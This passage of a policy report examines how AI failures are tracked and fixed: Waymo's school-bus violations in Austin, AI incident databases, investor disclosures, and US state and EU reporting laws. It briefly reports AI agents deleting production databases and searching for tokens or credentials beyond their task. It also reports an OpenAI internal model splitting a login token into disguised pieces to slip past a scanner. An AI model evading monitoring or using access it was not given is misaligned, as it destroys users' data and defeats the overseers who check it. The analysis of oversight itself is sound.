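Waymo's strongest claim came in November 2026, when it told reporters that it had made "significant improvements" and received no citations since March. Austin had about 21 weeks of school between the violation on 25 March and that statement. At 0.9 violations a week, the district would have issued about 19 citations. By the rule of three, no citations in 21 weeks puts the rate below about one every seven weeks, which is at least 90% lower than in autumn 2025.

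If Waymo's claim is true, and its cars still meet Austin's school buses as often as before, then the cars have improved there. The school district could check the claim against its own records. The claim is much weaker evidence about places with few cameras, where a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a ticket.

NHTSA's statement that most incidents came after the update does not contradict this. Many of them may have happened before April, and some may never have led to a citation. Austin's schools were also open for only about 13 weeks between August 2025 and the update, but for about 36 between the update and the recall query. If NHTSA's count covers that whole period and the weekly rate never changed, almost three-quarters of the incidents would have come after the update. If that share was just over half, the weekly rate would have fallen by more than half, and if it was 90%, the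 rate would have roughly tripled.

Even a weekly rate becomes misleading when the fleet grows. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) links to an October report that Waymo plans to expand its fleet fivefold, to 20,000 vehicles. If each car committed half as many violations around school buses, the total could still rise to two and a half times its present level.

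### Are Waymo's cars better than human drivers?

Waymo says it is confident that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. Humans do commit most of the violations. NewsNation reports that by the time the Austin district had recorded 19 violations by Waymo, it had mailed more than 6,700 citations since August 2025. Blad cites a survey-based estimate of 42 million illegal passes a year nationwide.

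These totals don't settle the question either, because there are far more human drivers. Waymo's cars accounted for about 0.28% of Austin's citations. If they made up 1% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, they broke the law less than a third as often as human drivers, but if they made up only 0.1%, they broke it almost three times as often. Waymo could support its claim by publishing how often its cars met stopped school buses in Austin, along with an estimate of how many human drivers met the same buses.

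Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January were not Waymo's, which shows how common the offence is. But matching local driving habits is a poor standard for a company that promises to be safer. A fault in Waymo's software can also appear in every car at once, although Waymo can fix them all within days.

Waymo also points out that none of these incidents led to a collision, and says in its recall report that the sensors for detecting and avoiding people kept working while the cars passed the buses. This is reassuring about the cars' ability to avoid a child they can see, but the law exists because a child may step out from where no driver or sensor can see. The 24 passes without a collision are also too few to rule out a collision risk as high as about 12% per pass.

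### What the cameras on the buses added

Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case of the August fault, and its engineers found the cause. The district's cameras mattered more afterwards, because they showed people outside the company that the violations had continued.

Hospitals seldom track whether an error returns after a fix. The Austin district could do so at little extra cost because the cameras it already used to ticket drivers had recorded Waymo's cars before, during and after the update. The district had its own reasons to press Waymo, including unpaid fines and its responsibility for its students, but other people could watch the videos and judge for themselves. NTSB investigators relied on video to establish that the car on 12 January had stopped before it contacted remote staff.

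Complaints are easier to set aside when they come without a count of incidents. NewsNation reported that Austin police told Waymo in regular meetings in autumn 2025 that its cars were disregarding officers' directions. Waymo said it was making progress. A year later, it recalled its whole fleet because the cars could fail to stay stopped for police hand signals. The two problems may have had different causes, but nobody had published figures that could show whether the first was improving.

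The cameras capture only vehicles that fail to stop, so the district knows how often Waymo's cars broke the law but not how often they stopped correctly. Waymo is in a position to know both, and NHTSA has asked for both. The district could also estimate how often Waymo's cars fail to stop, as a share of all their encounters with stopped buses, by recording continuously on a sample of routes and counting every encounter.

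## AI incident databases and reporting laws: who acts on the reports

Most AI products have nothing like the cameras on Austin's school buses, so people outside the company usually hear about a failure only if a user, a journalist or the company describes it. Public databases collect these accounts, and new laws in the United States and the European Union require companies to report the most serious failures to a government body. A report can lead to a change in a system only if it reaches someone who can change the system or make the company change it.

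### What the AI Incident Database records

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of harms and near harms involving AI. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. Each incident has a number, a title, a date and a list of the organisations that allegedly developed and deployed the system. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) counted 1,597 incidents in a copy of the database from 27 July 2026.

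In August 2026, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that an AI scribe, a program that writes notes during medical appointments, had falsely recorded that a patient took illegal drugs. About five weeks later, the database listed the story as incident 1695. The database has no standard field for a fix or a recurrence, so readers who want to know whether the company corrected the scribe have to look for later news coverage.

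Information about causes is patchy. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, some of whom work on the database, reviewed more than 750 incidents and two schemes that researchers have used to classify them. One scheme covers technical causes, but the people applying it often have to infer the cause from a news story. Of the 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026, 398 (29%) have entries that list only individuals or unspecified actors, and so don't identify a company that could fix the problem.

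The number of entries in the database is also a poor measure of how often failures recur. One entry can cover an ongoing episode, so all 24 of Waymo's early violations in Austin could count as a single incident. Entries can also appear years late. In September 2026, editors added a case about a police officer whose arrest was in the news in October 2022.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that groups news reports about AI incidents and hazards. It covers more events than databases maintained by editors, but its reports need more checking. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined the monitor with two such databases. They had to screen the monitor's reports to confirm that harm had occurred and that AI had contributed to it. Of the resulting 9,001 incidents, 68% came only from the monitor.

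### Following one accident to a fix

Documents from outside the databases sometimes show how a recorded incident led to a fix. In October 2023, a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car knocked her into its path, then dragged her while trying to pull over. After news coverage and action by regulators, Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles so that a car would stay still after a similar collision.

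Cruise identified and changed a particular behaviour in the recall, but there was little chance to see whether the change lasted, because California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

Allmendinger and colleagues give two other examples of companies making changes after incidents. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement, and Snap added safeguards to its chatbot. The researchers attribute all three changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press.

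### What companies tell investors

US-listed companies must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Chincholikar and Chawla tested whether AI incidents appear in these disclosures. They matched 307 incidents to 21 US-listed companies and searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the 12 months after each incident.

| Closest match in the filings | Incidents |
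|---|---|
| The specific incident | 4 (1.3%) |
| A related lawsuit or investigation only | 3 (1.0%) |
| General language about the same technology or type of harm | 278 (90.6%) |
| Nothing related | 22 (7.2%) |

Of the four specific disclosures, one came from Zillow, which took charges of about $304 million to close a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. Two came from General Motors, including one linked to a $478 million restructuring of Cruise, and the fourth from Meta, which named a lawsuit. The general language was often only loosely relevant, matching either the technology or the harm but not both in 194 of the 278 cases.

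The search probably missed few disclosures. The researchers read all the relevant filings for 40 of the other incidents and found no disclosures that the search had missed, though this result is also consistent with a miss rate of up to about 7%.

The study measures what companies disclose to investors, which is a poor guide to whether they repaired anything. Alphabet had 86 incidents in the sample and identified none of them in its filings, yet its subsidiary Waymo has recalled its software several times. A failure can also seriously harm people without being large enough to matter to Alphabet's shareholders.

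Allmendinger and colleagues studied 1,901 incidents and found that about half were disclosed, a much higher share than in the smaller study. They counted a filing as disclosure if it warned of the same type of risk, even if it never mentioned the incident. The companies themselves reported only 33 of the incidents (1.7%), which is close to the smaller study's result.

By their broader measure, companies' warnings to investors in filings covered 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. For example, the filings did not cover changes to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Harms like this rarely give any one person a strong legal claim, so the company has less financial reason to disclose them or to fix the cause.

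### What the laws require

Three US states have passed laws on reporting incidents with frontier models, which they define as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, use the same four categories of critical safety incident as California's SB 53:

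- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from certain dangerous uses or behaviours of a model;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

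The EU AI Act covers a wider range of harm. For high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medical devices, a serious incident can be a single death, serious harm to a person's health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU, high-risk systems |
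|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | National market surveillance authority |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Must the company investigate the cause? | Not explicitly | Not explicitly | Not explicitly | Yes |
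| Must it correct the fault? | Not explicitly | Not explicitly | Not explicitly | Yes |
| Must it prove that the fix worked? | No | No | No | Not explicitly |
| Must anyone publish the report? | No | No | No | No |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from the discovery of the incident. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

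The reports can be very brief. New York and Illinois require the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies and "a short and plain statement" describing it. Counsel Stack's copy of the California law lists the same items. None of the three laws requires the cause, the fix or any later count of similar failures.

A company may not know the cause of a failure within 72 hours. Anthropic, for example, needed more than a week to confirm one of the bugs in Claude Code. In New York and Illinois, a developer that learns more after reporting may amend its report but doesn't have to. The government could therefore have a record of the failure and never find out why it happened.

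The state laws could still require a repair indirectly. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework describing how they respond to critical incidents, and New York and Illinois can fine them for not following it. A developer that promises to investigate each incident and retest the system must then do so, but it can avoid the obligation by promising less. From 2028, Illinois will also require annual independent audits of whether developers comply with its rules on frameworks. An auditor could check whether the developer followed its own procedure, though not necessarily whether the procedure worked.

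The EU rules are stronger as written. Article 73 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider to investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. The provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The reporting deadline shortens to ten days after a death and two days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

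But those duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 55, a separate rule for the most powerful general-purpose models, has applied since August 2025. It requires providers of these models to report serious incidents and "possible corrective measures" to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

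### Has any report led to a change?

There is no public evidence that a report under any of these laws has led to a change in an AI system. New York's and Illinois's laws have not taken effect. California's has, but its first annual summary of incidents is not due until 1 January 2027. In August 2026, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, a page that tracks these summaries, listed none as filed.

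This doesn't show that the California law has failed. Individual reports are confidential, so a developer may have reported an incident and fixed the fault without the public knowing. The law also covers such extreme events that there may have been nothing to report.

The annual summaries may not show whether reported faults are fixed for good either. New York's first is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029, and both will contain anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents officials have reviewed. The laws do not require the summaries to include how many faults developers corrected or how many came back.

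### Could companies learn from one another's reports?

The main argument for shared reporting is that a report of one company's failure could prevent another's. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, argues for a system like those used in healthcare and transport, because many risks from AI appear only after release. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends mandatory reports to an independent body.

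Such a system might have helped prevent the deletion of PocketOS's database. Anthropic had already logged a similar search for tokens by another agent. If Railway and Cursor had seen a report of that case, Railway might have restricted its tokens and Cursor might have blocked the search. They might also have done nothing, since Replit's well-publicised deletion of a database nine months earlier had not been enough to make them act.

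None of the three state laws would have required a report of either deletion, because nobody was hurt and the losses were far below $1 billion. The laws focus on rare disasters, but other companies may learn the most from smaller failures that happen often enough to study.

Lowering the reporting threshold also has drawbacks. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a US think tank, warns that a very broad mandate would burden companies and might produce little useful information. Hospitals' experience with mass reporting supports him. Thierer would rather focus on critical incidents. Another option is to require reports of near misses in a few narrow categories, such as an agent using a credential that nobody had given it for the task.

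Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to learning between companies. All three states exempt incident reports from public-records laws. Officials in New York and Illinois can pass the reports to other parts of government, but the reporting provisions don't include a way to send them to other developers. Few companies train models this large, so officials may have to conceal which company was involved by removing the technical details that other developers would need to check their own systems.

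There are good reasons for some secrecy. A detailed account of how a model evaded monitoring could help someone reproduce the attack, and a company may write more candidly if its competitors cannot read the report. Chincholikar and Chawla cite research from other safety-critical fields that found confidential or non-punitive channels strongly affected how many incidents people reported.

Some evidence also supports publication. Allmendinger and colleagues cite one study in which injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. In another study, AI companies narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit published them. In both cases the public got figures that someone could measure again later, which a short description of one incident doesn't provide.

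*Liability* may also discourage reporting. The New York and Illinois laws do not let private individuals sue over violations, but companies can still be sued under other laws. The maximum fine for a first failure to report is $1 million, or less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. If a lawsuit could cost much more than the fine, a company might decide not to report, especially if it thinks nobody else will. Illinois makes staying silent less attractive by protecting employees who report certain dangers or violations. Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously within the company, and give them monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken.

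The definitions leave developers a lot of discretion, so two companies could see the same behaviour and reach different conclusions about whether to report it. Neither the New York nor the Illinois law defines "loss of control", and the fourth category of incident is also hard to apply. For example, OpenAI's internal model split a login token into two disguised pieces to get past a scanner. That looks like an attempt to deceive a control during real use, but a lawyer could argue that it did not show a *materially* higher catastrophic risk.

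The agencies also need people who can understand the reports. Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a briefing from a company that sells technology to governments, points out that Illinois's emergency management agency will have to build the capacity to handle highly technical information. Money may be less of a problem, since New York and Illinois will charge large developers the cost of administering the laws. Both states require officials to review developers' reports, but the reporting provisions don't empower them to order a repair. NHTSA, by contrast, can demand a new recall if a carmaker's first remedy fails.

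New York may be able to close part of this gap without another law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the state's new office can make rules. If that power is broad enough, the office could ask for a second report a few months after each incident, giving the cause, the fix and the number of similar failures since.
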